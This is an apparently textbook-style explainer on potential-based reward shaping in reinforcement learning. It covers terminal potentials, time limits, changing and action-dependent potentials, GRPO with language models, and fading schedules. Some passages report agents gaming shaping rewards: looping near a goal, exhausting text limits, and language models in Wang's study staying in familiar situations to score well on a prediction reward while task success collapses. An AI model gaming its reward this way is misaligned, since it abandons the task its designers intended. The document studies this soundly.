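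The slides show the results only as learning curves. Forbes and colleagues report that shaping with an estimate of the values helped the agent learn the route through a series of goals faster. According to *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Ng, Harada and Russell also pointed out that a potential can help even if it is far from the true values. However, the grids were easy for a distance-based potential because they had no walls, so the distance to the goal equaled the length of the shortest path.

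### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Potential-based shaping can affect learning even though it leaves every difference between Q-values unchanged. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains why for agents that store their Q-values in a table. An agent with this shaping behaves exactly like an agent without it that starts with each Q-value raised by Φ(s).

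To see this, compare two Q-learning agents. The first gets the shaping reward. The second doesn't, but its initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s). After a step, Q-learning moves the Q-value in proportion to an error, which for the first agent is

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)

The terms can be regrouped as

r + γ max [Q(s', a') + Φ(s')] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

The quantities in square brackets are the second agent's Q-values, so this is also the second agent's error. Both agents therefore make the same update, and their Q-values still differ by Φ(s). By induction, this remains true as long as they have the same experiences.

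They will have the same experiences, apart from luck, if they choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state and ignore the absolute level. Wiewiora calls such rules advantage-based. These include always taking the action with the highest Q-value, taking it except for occasional random moves (ε-greedy), and softmax, which picks actions with higher Q-values with higher probability.

The equivalence also applies to the penalty of 1 per step, which helped an agent explore in an earlier section. Let γ be 0.99 and give every state a potential of 100, except the goal, which has 0. The shaping reward is then

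- 0.99 × 100 − 100 = −1 for every step that doesn't reach the goal
- 0 − 100 = −100 for the step that does

Adding this to a task reward of 99 for reaching the goal gives the agent −1 at every step, including the last. So with discounting, the minimum-time reward is a goal reward plus potential-based shaping. Wiewiora's result implies that an agent that starts with Q-values of zero and receives −1 per step acts exactly like one that starts with Q-values of 100 and receives 99 at the goal. No action can be worth more than 99, so starting values of 100 are too high, which is necessary for the penalty to encourage exploration.

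Wiewiora concludes that designers who store Q-values in a table should set the initial values instead of shaping the reward. He also warns that a badly chosen potential can slow learning, just as badly chosen initial Q-values can. With continuous states there is no table to initialize, so shaping may be more practical.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* cautions against assuming the equivalence for nonlinear function approximation, such as neural networks, or for policies that depend on the absolute level of the values. A related identity holds for algorithms such as PPO that learn a value estimate alongside the policy. If that estimate is exactly Φ(s) lower than it would be without shaping, the temporal-difference errors are unchanged. In practice the network has to learn this offset, and *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* notes that rescaling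 the rewards during training, which is common with PPO, makes the identity only approximate.

### Where the episode ends

After the intermediate terms cancel, γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, points out that when episodes end, γⁿΦ(sₙ) can change the best policy, because the agent's actions determine where and when the episode ends.

His example has two end states. From a state with a potential of 0, one action leads to an end state with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Another leads to an end state with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should obviously take the reward of 100. With shaping, the two actions earn

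- wrong end state: 1,000γ
- right end state: 100 + 10γ

The wrong choice earns more if 990γ > 100, or γ > 10/99 (about 0.101). Almost every discount factor in use is higher than that. At γ = 0.99, the wrong choice earns 990 and the right one earns 109.9.

Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the shaping reward on the final step, but this only moves the problem back by one step. If the state before the wrong end has a potential of 1,000, the agent receives 1,000γ for entering it, and no later step subtracts that reward. Setting the potential to 0 in every state where the episode ends, while keeping the shaping reward on the last step, solves this because the final step then subtracts the potential the agent has built up. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) similarly explains that each step subtracts the potential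 added by the previous step, and that no step follows the last state to subtract its potential.

This rule makes the shaping reward for the final step strongly negative if the potential rises from zero toward the goal. Suppose Φ in the corridor is the fraction of the distance covered, so it is 0 at the start and 0.95 in the last cell before the goal. Setting Φ to 0 at the goal makes the final shaping reward −0.95. With the reward of 1 for succeeding, the agent nets only 0.05 on that step. A designer might well mistake this for a bug, but the optimum is still correct because the agent has already received shaping rewards for its progress.

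If the potential is zero at terminal states and negative everywhere else, the final step always brings a positive shaping reward, even when the episode ends in failure. For example, if there is a pit next to the corridor's halfway cell, where Φ is −0.5, falling in earns a shaping reward of 0.5, while a step toward the goal earns 0.055. But over the whole episode, shaping adds 1 to the return whether the episode ends in the pit or at the goal, so which ending is better still depends on the goal reward.

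### Time limits

An episode can also stop because time runs out, and the right potential then depends on the learning algorithm. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a widely used programming interface for reinforcement learning, calls an episode truncated if it could have continued but ran out of time, and terminated if it reached a state from which no more reward can follow.

The algorithm counts the last state's value as zero after a termination, but after a truncation it can bootstrap from its estimate of that value, so the agent learns as if the episode had continued. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) modified PPO to bootstrap after truncations, and found in a small grid that an agent without this bootstrapping did not learn the best policy for unlimited time.

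If the algorithm doesn't bootstrap past the time limit, the limit is a real end for the agent, so the potential has to be 0 in whichever state it has reached. Grześ includes this case in his rule. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past that state.

If the designer forgets to do this, the leftover is γⁿΦ(sₙ), whose size depends on the length of the episode. The grid experiments above had a limit of 324 steps, and 0.99³²⁴ is about 0.04, so the leftover was small. It is much larger in the corridor with a limit of 20 steps. An agent that times out at the start collects shaping of 0.18, and one that times out next to the goal collects 0.96. The difference of 0.78 is nearly as large as the 0.826 that the goal is worth from the start.

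If the algorithm does bootstrap, setting the potential to 0 at the time limit is the mistake. In the shaped task, the value of the last state is V(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ), where V(sₙ) is its value without shaping. With the usual potential, the last update moves the Q-value toward

r + γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s) + γ[V(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ)] = r + γV(sₙ) − Φ(s)

This is the unshaped target minus Φ(s), as it should be. If the designer replaces the first Φ(sₙ) with 0, the second no longer cancels, and the target is off by −γΦ(sₙ).

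| | Φ keeps its usual value at the limit | Φ is 0 at the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No bootstrapping past the limit | Off by γΦ(sₙ) | Correct |
| Bootstrapping past the limit | Correct | Off by −γΦ(sₙ) |

In the corridor with a potential from −1 to 0, the error in the lower right of the table adds 0.99 to the target when the agent times out at the start, but only about 0.05 when it times out next to the goal. The error therefore rewards the agent for being far from the goal when time runs out. It is an easy mistake to make because papers commonly state the rule as a potential of zero at the end of the episode without defining what counts as an end.

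### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this is safe if each potential is the one in force at the time:

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s') − Φₜ(s)

The shaping reward uses the potential at step t for s and the potential at step t + 1 for s'. The next step subtracts that same Φₜ₊₁(s'), so the terms cancel as before and leave −Φ₀(s₀). If the program instead used the new potential for both states, each step would leave a remainder equal to the change in the potential of s.

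*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* lists the conditions under which a potential can change during training and leave the best policy unchanged. The task reward and the dynamics must not change. In a task without an end, the potentials must stay bounded, and in a task with an end, the final potential must be fixed regardless of the last action. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep refining a potential throughout training, with a potential of 0 in all terminal states. Wiewiora's equivalence doesn't hold for changing potentials because, as Forbes and colleagues mention, Devlin and Kudenko proved that no choice of initial Q-values can replace a changing potential.

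### Potentials that depend on the action

Sometimes the designer knows which actions are good but not which states are. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the potential to pairs of a state and an action:

F = γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a)

Here a' is the action the agent takes next. The sum still cancels except for −Φ(s, a), which depends on the action. Suppose the designer recommends going right at the start of the corridor by giving that action a potential of 0.1, with 0 for going left. The Q-value of going right falls from 0.826 to 0.726, while that of going left stays at 0.818, so an agent that picks the action with the larger Q-value goes left, against the designer's advice. To follow the best policy, the agent has to add the potential back and choose the action with the largest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

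In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to let designers use any reward as advice without having to find a potential. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) explains the method and shows that its guarantee of leaving the best policy unchanged is wrong.

The method learns the potential during training. It treats the advice with its sign reversed as a reward, and learns Φ(s, a) as the Q-value for that reward. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies on average

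Φ(s, a) = −advice + γΦ(s', a')

Rearranging this gives γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) = advice. The agent therefore receives exactly the advice the designer wrote, in the form of a difference in potential.

Since the potential depends on the action, the agent should have to add it back. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the agent only needed to add back the initial potential Φ₀, which they set to zero, so no correction was necessary. Behboudian and colleagues found that this is true only for the first action of the first episode. From any later step t, the sum reduces to −Φₜ(s, a), and the potential is no longer zero by then. This fits the converse, because a method that gives the agent arbitrary advice as reward can't leave the best policy unchanged for every kind of advice.

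The original experiments hadn't revealed the flaw because they used only good advice, which did help the agents learn faster. Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice in a 2 × 2 grid, where the agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and the adviser gave it 1 for moves away from the goal. The original method never settled on the best policy, even with more exploration. Adding back Φₜ fixed this but made the method useless, because even with good advice the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice.

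The slowdown comes from the timing of the correction. Positive advice makes Φ increasingly negative during training. The agent's rewards were computed with earlier values of Φ, but the agent adds back the latest value, which is lower. This subtracts too much from the actions that the adviser recommends. Behboudian and colleagues then proposed a different method, in which the influence of the advice fades during training.

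Forbes and colleagues derive a general condition that covers all these cases. If the potential may depend on anything, including the agent's whole history, what remains of the shaping from step t onward is

γⁿ⁻ᵗΦₙ − Φₜ

where n is the step at which the episode ends. The optimal policies are unchanged if the expected value of this remainder doesn't depend on the action at step t. A potential that depends only on the state, with a value of 0 at the end, is the simplest way to meet the condition. The two terms can also each depend on the action as long as the dependence cancels, which Forbes and colleagues use to convert other rewards to a safe form.

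## Why does a safe shaping reward sometimes fail to speed up training?

Policy invariance guarantees that shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent finds that policy faster. Potential-based shaping leaves the differences between actions' true Q-values in each state unchanged, so it can help only while the agent's estimates are still wrong. The effect on an algorithm that bootstraps depends on how the shaping rewards compare with the initial Q-values. An algorithm that learns from whole-episode returns gains much less, because most of the shaping reward cancels when the rewards are summed.

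### Initial Q-values

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* shows that shaping can fail to speed up training even when the potential is V\*, the value of each state under the best policy. With this potential, the combined reward is zero for every optimal action and negative for every other action. Müller and Kudenko used it to train Q-learning agents to cross a 25 × 25 grid, with a task reward only at the goal, and varied the initial Q-values. Agents that started with Q-values of 1 or −1 did not find the best policy within 100,000 steps. Agents that started at 0 learned fast but took much longer to perform consistently. Learning was both quick and stable only when the initial value was very close to zero but not exactly zero. The paper gives this value as 0.01, but its argument implies one just below zero, so it is probably −0.01.

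The first update explains these results. Before the agent has learned anything, all Q-values have the same initial value Q₀, so the update moves the Q-value of the chosen action toward r' + γQ₀, where r' is the combined reward. The Q-value rises if

r' > (1 − γ)Q₀

and falls if r' is smaller. Shaping guides the agent well when good actions earn more than this threshold and bad actions earn less.

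In the 21-cell corridor with γ = 0.99 and V\* as the potential, a step right earns 0 and a step left earns between −0.008 and −0.020, depending on the cell. The table shows how the first update changes each Q-value.

| Initial Q-value | Threshold | After a step right | After a step left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | Falls | Falls |
| 0 | 0 | Stays the same | Falls |
| −0.1 | −0.001 | Rises | Falls |
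| −2 | −0.02 | Rises | Rises |

At −0.1, the agent prefers going right in a cell after trying it there once. At 0, a correct step leaves that action's Q-value equal to those of untried actions, so the agent doesn't yet prefer it. At 1, trying any action lowers its Q-value, so the agent keeps switching between actions until the Q-values have fallen by about 1.

When Q-values start at −2, the agent repeats whatever it tried first. If it starts by walking into the wall at the left end, the Q-value of going left rises toward −0.826 while the Q-value of going right stays at −2. Only a random exploratory move can then get the agent out of the first cell.

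### Shifting the potential

A designer who stores Q-values in a table can simply choose good initial values. With a neural network, they depend on the random initial weights, and the estimates for unvisited states can change whenever the network learns about other states. Müller and Kudenko therefore adjust the potential instead. They add a constant c to the potential of every state except end states, which changes each shaping reward by −(1 − γ)c. If an ordinary step has a task reward of r, the right constant is

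c = r / (1 − γ) − Q₀

This cancels both the task reward and the initial Q-value, so shaping rewards the designer intended to be positive raise a Q-value and those intended to be negative lower it. For example, if Q₀ = −2 and r = 0, then c is 2.

One test of the shift used a grid, a distance-based potential, three initial Q-values and γ = 0.95. When the task reward came only at the goal, agents found the best policy within 250,000 steps only if the shift matched their initial Q-values.

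The drawback appears at the end of the episode, where the potential has to be zero. With a task reward of −1 per step and Q₀ = 0, the constant is −20, so the agent receives a shaping reward of about 20 on the last step, wherever the episode ends. In the grid with this step penalty, some agents learned very quickly and others not at all. Those that failed kept returning to a cell where an earlier episode had run out of time.

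Shifting rewards in the wrong direction can be worse than not shifting them. In Cart Pole, an agent earns 1 for each step it keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. Müller and Kudenko trained DQN on this task with a potential based on the pole's angle. Shaping sped up learning when they left the rewards alone or shifted them down, but agents performed extremely badly when they shifted the rewards up. A likely reason is that raising each reward by 1 at γ = 0.99 means lowering the potential by 100. The agent then receives a shaping reward of about 100 when the pole falls, far more than an untrained agent expects from keeping it up.

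In Mountain Car, a car has to build up speed to climb a hill and receives a reward of -1 at every step. The formula gives an upward shift of about 1 for these rewards, and that shift produced the best policies.

Making the potential larger doesn't solve the problem. With the corridor potential that rises from 0 to 0.95, the step into the goal earns only 0.05 in total. Doubling the potential changes this to 1 − 1.9 = −0.9, so an agent whose Q-values start at zero learns from its first success to avoid the goal. Reaching the goal is still the best policy, but the agent needs more experience to learn this.

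### Progress with a negative reward

Discounting can give a step forward the wrong sign. If a step raises the potential from Φ to Φ + δ, the shaping reward is

γ(Φ + δ) − Φ = γδ − (1 − γ)Φ

The shaping reward is negative whenever the gain in potential, δ, is less than (1 − γ)Φ / γ. With γ = 0.99 and Φ = 100, the agent has to gain at least about 1.01 to avoid a penalty. A gain of 1 earns −0.01, while a gain of 5 earns 3.95. Standing still earns −1, so small progress is still better than none. But if untried actions have Q-values of zero, the agent will prefer them to a good action that earned −0.01 on its first try.

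When the potential is positive and rises toward the goal, the problem is worst near the goal. In a very long corridor where Φ is the number of cells covered, a step to the right from cell k earns 0.99 − 0.01k, which is negative after cell 99. Negative potentials have the opposite fault. They can reward steps that lower the potential, and the effect is worst far from the goal. At Φ = −100, a step that lowers the potential by 1 earns 0.01.

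Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem with a potential that grows exponentially. They scale the original potential to run from 0 to 1, then raise 32 to that power. Whether a step earns a positive reward then depends only on how much the scaled potential rises, not on its current value. With γ = 0.95, any rise above about 0.015 is enough.

### A running robot

Another remedy is to leave γ out of the shaping formula, though this gives up the exact guarantee. Jeon, Heim and colleagues did this in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) after finding that discounted shaping made learning unstable. They used PPO to train a simulated humanoid robot to run at commanded speeds. The baseline reward covered speed and turning, and penalized falls, jerky movement and excessive force. The shaping rewards encouraged an upright body, a height of 0.60 meters and a symmetrical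 leg position.

With γ = 0.99 in the formula, a robot that stays perfectly upright, with a potential of 1, would lose 0.01 per step, while one that leans so far that its potential is near zero would lose almost nothing. Without γ, neither would lose anything. Removing γ leaves a small permanent reward for posture, but for uprightness it is only 1/500 of the direct reward that Jeon and colleagues used for comparison.

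They trained ten policies with the baseline reward alone, ten with direct shaping rewards and ten with the same shaping rewards in potential-based form. For a fair comparison, they scored every policy by the baseline reward. The potential-based policies learned only slightly faster and ended only slightly better. Their variance between runs was lower, at 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for no shaping.

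The clearer benefit of potential-based shaping was that performance depended less on the reward weights. Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each shaping reward from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Large weights on the direct rewards made the robot run worse, especially the weight on staying upright, because a runner has to lean and sway. The potential-based versions worked about equally well across the range.

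Shaping also affected how the robot ran. Policies trained without it tended to turn the legs inward, which probably helped the robot avoid falls early in training but made fast turns harder. Both kinds of shaping corrected this gait. So a potential can help an agent avoid poor behavior even when it hardly changes the speed of learning.

### Learning from whole episodes

PPO partly relies on sums of rewards over many steps, in which much of a potential-based reward cancels. The effect is easiest to see in a simpler policy-gradient method that waits for the episode to end and then makes each action more or less likely according to the return that followed it. Let Gₜ be the task return from step t onward. If the potential is zero at the end, the shaped return is

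G'ₜ = Gₜ − Φ(sₜ)

The potential subtracts the same amount whichever action the agent chose. Such an amount is called a baseline, and it has no effect on the average update. If π(a) is the probability of action a, and ∇log π(a) is the change to the policy that makes a more likely, the baseline contributes

−Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) Φ(s) = −Φ(s) ∇Σ π(a) = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1.

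A baseline can still make learning less noisy. If an agent succeeds half the time from some state, each return from that state is 1 or 0. With a potential of 0.5, the returns become 0.5 and −0.5, so the agent learns from its failures as well as its successes. But a poor potential adds noise, and many policy-gradient algorithms already learn a baseline.

If every attempt fails, the potential provides no useful signal to an agent that learns only from whole-episode returns. Suppose one agent reaches the last cell of the corridor just as time runs out and another spends the whole episode walking into the wall. The first agent earns shaping rewards along the way, but the last step subtracts them, so both agents have a shaped return of −Φ(s₀). A bootstrapping agent could have learned from each reward as it arrived.

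### Keeping the final potential

The cancellation is complete in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm scores each attempt by comparing its total reward R with the rest of the group:

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

All the attempts begin in the same state, so −Φ(s₀) disappears when the algorithm subtracts the mean. If every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero with or without potential-based shaping.

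On hard tasks, groups of attempts often contain no success. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) calculate in *TEV* that if a model succeeds 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. At a success rate of 1%, the figure is 92%.

In one study, language-model agents train on long computing tasks, such as building a clean database from six months of messy sales records. A program generates the correct answer first and then corrupts the input files, so after every turn it can compare the agent's work with known correct intermediate results and compute a potential Φ between 0 and 1. Each stage's credit can't exceed the credit of the weakest stage it depends on, so a correct summary of a wrong table earns nothing.

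Hu and colleagues deliberately keep the potential at the end of the attempt. The total reward is therefore

success + λΦ(s_T)

where success is 1 or 0, s_T is the final state and λ is 0.25. Setting the final potential to zero would restore policy invariance, but it would also make all failed attempts equal again. In a test with 24 groups of eight attempts at versions of the database task, none of the 192 attempts earned the success reward. With the final potential, the total rewards varied within every group.

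The new objective still ranks any successful attempt above any failed one, because success earns 1.25 and failure at most 0.25. However, it can rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose one policy succeeds 10% of the time and gets 90% of the way on average when it fails. Another succeeds 20% of the time but makes no progress when it fails. Their average rewards are about 0.33 and 0.25, so the less successful policy ranks higher. Hu and colleagues show that this misordering can happen only if the success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

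Researchers measured the benefit by training a 9-billion-parameter model with different rewards and testing it on 18 long tasks, with five attempts at each.

| Reward during training | Average score | Tasks solved at least once | GPU-hours per training step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 0.25 | 1 | – |
| Success only | 0.25 | 1 | 16.7 |
| Success and changes in Φ | 0.29 | 2 | 9.0 |
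| Success and Φ itself at every turn | 0.29 | 1 | 9.7 |

The number of solved tasks rose by one, so the reduction in computation is the stronger result. Training discards and replaces groups whose rewards are all equal, which happens less often when failed attempts earn different rewards. Rewarding agents with Φ itself at every turn led more of them to use up their text limit before submitting their work, much like the agents in earlier examples that earned rewards for staying near a goal.

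### When normalization magnifies a small reward

Keeping the final potential is risky if it doesn't measure progress on the task. In a group where every attempt fails, the rewards differ only by λΦ(s_T). Dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ, so reducing it, the usual way to limit a shaping reward, has no effect on these groups. If four failed attempts have potentials of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, whether λ is 0.1 or 0.001.

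Wang (2026) reports a severe example of this problem in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. Wang trained language models on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. At every step, the model also predicted features of its next observation. Success earned a reward of 10, and the shaping reward was 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy from one step to the next. The shaping rewards could total at most 0.1 over an episode, or 1% of the reward for success.

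The theorem for potential-based shaping doesn't cover this prediction reward, although the formula is similar, because the potential scores the agent's own predictions and not the state of the environment. All 11 runs that kept the reward with standard GRPO normalization collapsed. The models learned to predict almost perfectly by staying in familiar situations, and in ALFWorld their success rate fell to about zero. A 4-billion-parameter model reached zero after 85 training steps, while the same model without the prediction reward succeeded in about 50% of episodes.

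Training with λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 produced the same collapse. The software compared individual steps across the group, which turned reward changes of at most about 0.1 into advantages of 5 to 9. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the success rate recovered to 51.6%. But a model trained the same way without the prediction reward reached 52.6%, so the reward didn't improve the success rate even when it no longer caused the collapse.

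Another test replaced prediction accuracy with random numbers that varied by the same amount. Success fell to 23.4%, which shows that magnified noise alone was harmful. The complete collapse occurred with a signal the model could learn to control.

Hu and colleagues cite this result and acknowledge that their own potential becomes the entire objective when every attempt fails. They consider this safe because their potential measures progress toward a known correct answer. Before using an environment, they check that 14 attempts to game the potential all earn zero.

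### Repaying a bonus later

Many useful per-step rewards are not differences in potential. An exploration bonus, for example, rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states and usually depends on where it has been before. Forbes and colleagues (2024) convert such rewards to a safe form with Generalized Reward Matching, which gives the agent each bonus as usual and subtracts it later in the same episode.

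The method later subtracts each bonus from the agent's reward, and the deduction grows with the delay to offset discounting. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 that is subtracted ten steps later requires a deduction of 1/0.99¹⁰, or about 1.106, which equals exactly 1 when discounted back to the step where the agent received the bonus. At any step, all future bonuses therefore cancel with their deductions, leaving only the deductions still due for earlier bonuses. The current action can't change the discounted total of those remaining deductions, so they don't affect which action is best. The method must subtract each bonus exactly once, never before the agent receives it, and no bonus can depend on future actions.

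The designer still has to choose how long to wait before subtracting each bonus from the agent's reward. Subtracting it immediately leaves the bonus with no effect. If the designer subtracts it one step later, the agent may soon learn that the bonus is worthless and stop exploring. Subtracting all the bonuses at the end lets them guide the agent for longer, but the last step then carries a large penalty, often just as the agent reaches the goal. Reducing each bonus by the average bonus makes that penalty smaller.

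Forbes and colleagues tested these choices in DoorKey, an 8 × 8 grid where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent sees only part of the grid, and its bonus for a location shrinks with each visit. The table shows PPO's results in the setting with the largest bonus, where γ was 0.995. Training lasted 10 million steps.

| Reward | Steps until the agent learned the task | Average episode length afterward |
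| --- | --- | --- |
| No bonus | Not learned | – |
| Ordinary bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | Not learned | – |
| Repaid at the end, average subtracted | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Repaid after 10 steps | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| Repaid after 10 steps, average subtracted | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Repaid after 1 step | 5.86 million | 35.7 |
| Repaid after 1 step, average subtracted | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

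The ordinary bonus helped the agent find the goal but also gave it a reason to delay, which made episodes much longer than necessary. With most of the safe versions, the agent learned faster and reached the goal more directly. The version that takes the bonus back at the end failed without the subtraction, and even with the subtraction the agent was still taking detours after 10 million steps. All the safe versions have the same best policy, so the differences between them come entirely from how the agent learned.

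With γ = 0.99, the agent learned in 2.95 million steps without a bonus and in 1.46 million with a smaller version of the ordinary bonus. Repaying this smaller bonus after ten steps reduced training to 1.01 million steps, but repaying it after one step increased training to 5.39 million. Training with a safe reward can therefore be considerably slower than training without shaping. The figures appear to come from one training run per setting, so small differences between them mean little.

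Forbes and colleagues also tested the conversion in Cliff Walking, a small grid with a dangerous edge. The conversion again kept the exploration bonus from causing the agent to settle on a worse policy.

### Correcting only harmful bonuses

The conversion worked less well in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with extremely rare rewards. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a bonus called random network distillation, which is large when a neural network predicts poorly because the agent has seen few similar situations. Neither Generalized Reward Matching nor gradually fading out the bonus did better than the ordinary bonus. Both methods preserved the best policy but weakened the incentive to explore, which the agent needed to find any task reward.

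Their alternative, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), changes a bonus only when it would alter the choice of action. It keeps separate estimates of future task rewards and future bonuses. Let L be the task return the agent loses by taking an action instead of the best one. Let B be the advantage in bonuses that the action offers:

B = F + γV_I(s') − V_I(s)

Here F is the immediate bonus, and V_I is the highest total of future bonuses the agent could collect while following an optimal policy for the task.

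If an action is worse for the task and B is at least as large as L, ADOPS reduces F until B is just below L. If an action is among the best for the task but B is negative, ADOPS raises F until B is zero. Otherwise it leaves the bonus unchanged.

Suppose an action loses 0.3 in task return but offers 0.5 more in bonuses. ADOPS cuts its bonus by slightly more than 0.2, so the action is no longer worth taking. If the bonus advantage were only 0.2, ADOPS would leave it unchanged. A method that takes back the full bonus would cancel the advantage in both cases. ADOPS can thus preserve more of the incentive to explore, and in Montezuma's Revenge it outperformed both the ordinary bonus and the earlier safe methods.

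This is consistent with the theorem that only potential-based rewards are safe in every environment, because that theorem assumes a designer who knows nothing about the task's rewards. ADOPS uses the task's own values, and its guarantee assumes that those values are exact, but the agent has to estimate them during training. Before it has found any task reward, the agent can't use its estimates to distinguish good actions from bad ones, so the correction is least reliable when the agent most needs to explore.

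## Can the shaping reward be removed or cancelled during training?

A designer can train with a shaping reward that changes the best policy, as long as they remove or cancel it before training ends. They can fade it out, introduce different rewards in a particular order, give the shaping reward to a separate agent, or take the bonuses back after a success. Each approach has sped up training in experiments. But an agent can keep a habit it learned from a shaping reward long after the reward is gone, and most of these methods depend on timing.

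### Fading the reward out

In the simplest version, the designer multiplies the shaping reward by a weight that falls to zero. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *CompetEvo*, train simulated animals to race past an opponent or push it out of a ring. Their reward is

R = κD + (1 − κ)S

where D is a dense reward for basic skills such as moving toward the goal line, and S is a sparse reward for winning or losing. The weight κ falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over 1,000 rounds of training. The wrestlers then train for another 1,000 rounds on S alone. The racers stop at round 1,000, so they never train on the task reward by itself.

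Such a period matters because a fading reward can distort the best policy almost until the fade ends. Suppose the corridor agent gets κ for each step to the right and 1 − κ for reaching the goal. Until κ drops below about 0.02, stepping back and forth next to the goal forever returns more than finishing. If κ fades over 1,000 rounds, the agent would train for the first 980 rounds on an objective whose best policy is never to finish.

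In *From Connectivity to Rewards*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a schedule in which the dense reward rises before it falls. Their agents have a high-level policy that picks a subgoal every ten steps and a low-level policy that tries to reach it. As the agent explores, the program builds a graph of up to 200 visited states. The link from one state to another gets stronger each time the agent goes from the first to the second within five steps. Links have a direction because some moves, such as falling into a chasm, are hard to undo. A neural network learns from the graph how strongly any two states are connected. The high-level policy earns extra reward for picking subgoals well connected to the current state, and the low-level policy earns it for reaching states well connected to the subgoal.

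A weight λ multiplies these extra rewards. Over 20,000 episodes, it changes as follows:

| Episodes | λ |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 2,000 | 0, because the graph is still unreliable |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | Rises to 1 |
| 4,000 to 15,000 | 1 |
| 15,000 to 17,000 | Falls to 0 |
| 17,000 to 20,000 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues withdraw the reward because it is not potential-based and so changes which policy is best. The schedule doesn't affect the low-level policy's penalty for distance from the subgoal.

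Adding the reward to four existing methods usually improved their results. With one of them, HLPS, a robot arm's success rate at pushing an object to a target rose from 56% to as much as 77%, averaged over ten runs. On the same task, giving the full reward from the first episode slowed learning, and keeping it until the end led to worse final performance than withdrawing it. The main experiments all used the same four switching points, so they don't show how much the exact timing matters on other tasks.

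Behboudian and colleagues fade out the designer's advice without ever adding it to the reward. In their method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the agent learns Q from the task reward alone. Separately, it learns Φ from the advice with its sign reversed, as in the flawed method they set out to replace. It then picks the action with the largest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The minus sign restores the preference for advised actions. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0, after which the agent chooses actions using Q alone.

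Suppose Q is 0.5 for going right and 0.6 for going left, and the advice adds 0.4ξ to the value of going right. The agent follows the advice as long as ξ is above 0.25. If the Q estimates don't change, it stops in the fifth episode with C = 5 and in the 39th with C = 50.

In the 2 × 2 grid where the earlier method had failed, agents with PIES found the best policy even with bad advice. With good advice, they learned faster than unshaped agents in a 20 × 20 grid (averaged over 50 runs) and in a pole-balancing task (averaged over 30). The weakness is that the best value of C depends on the quality of the advice. In the small grid, it was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice, so the designer has to know how good the advice is or try several values.

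### Why early habits can outlast the reward

Once the shaping reward's weight reaches zero, the best policy for the current reward is also the best policy for the terminal reward. The agent still has to find that policy, starting from what it learned earlier in training.

Suppose the corridor agent learned with a bonus of 0.1 for each step to the right and now steps back and forth next to the goal. It uses one-step Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1 and always takes the action with the highest Q-value. When the designer removes the bonus, the Q-values in the last cell are about 5 for turning back and 1.1 for finishing. Each update moves the old estimate a tenth of the way toward 0.99 times the estimate for the neighboring cell, which is just as outdated. The Q-value for turning back therefore shrinks by only about 0.1% per round trip, and the agent makes about 1,500 more round trips before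 it finishes.

If the agent never reached the goal while the bonus lasted, its Q-value for finishing may still be 0. Once the bonus is removed, the Q-value for turning back shrinks toward 0 but stays above it, so the agent loops forever unless it makes random moves. An algorithm that learns from whole-episode returns can get stuck too. If its policy almost always loops, nearly every episode now returns 0, which leaves it almost nothing to learn from.

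PIES avoids part of this problem because the advice never enters Q. But the advice still determines which actions the agent tries early on, and therefore which Q-values it has had a chance to learn. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their dense reward may similarly continue to affect exploration and the replay buffer, the memory of past steps from which the agent learns.

### Adding rewards in a different order

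*From Sparse to Dense* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order used in fading, which moves from a dense reward to a sparse one. Its agents first learn from a reward for reaching the goal and later also receive a potential-based reward for approaching it. Because the added reward is potential-based, it is safe to keep until the end of training. The method was inspired by how toddlers explore freely before they pursue particular goals.

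As written, their potential is highest at the goal and doesn't reset to zero when the episode ends. This adds a reward for finishing at the goal, which breaks the strict rule but fits the aim of these tasks.

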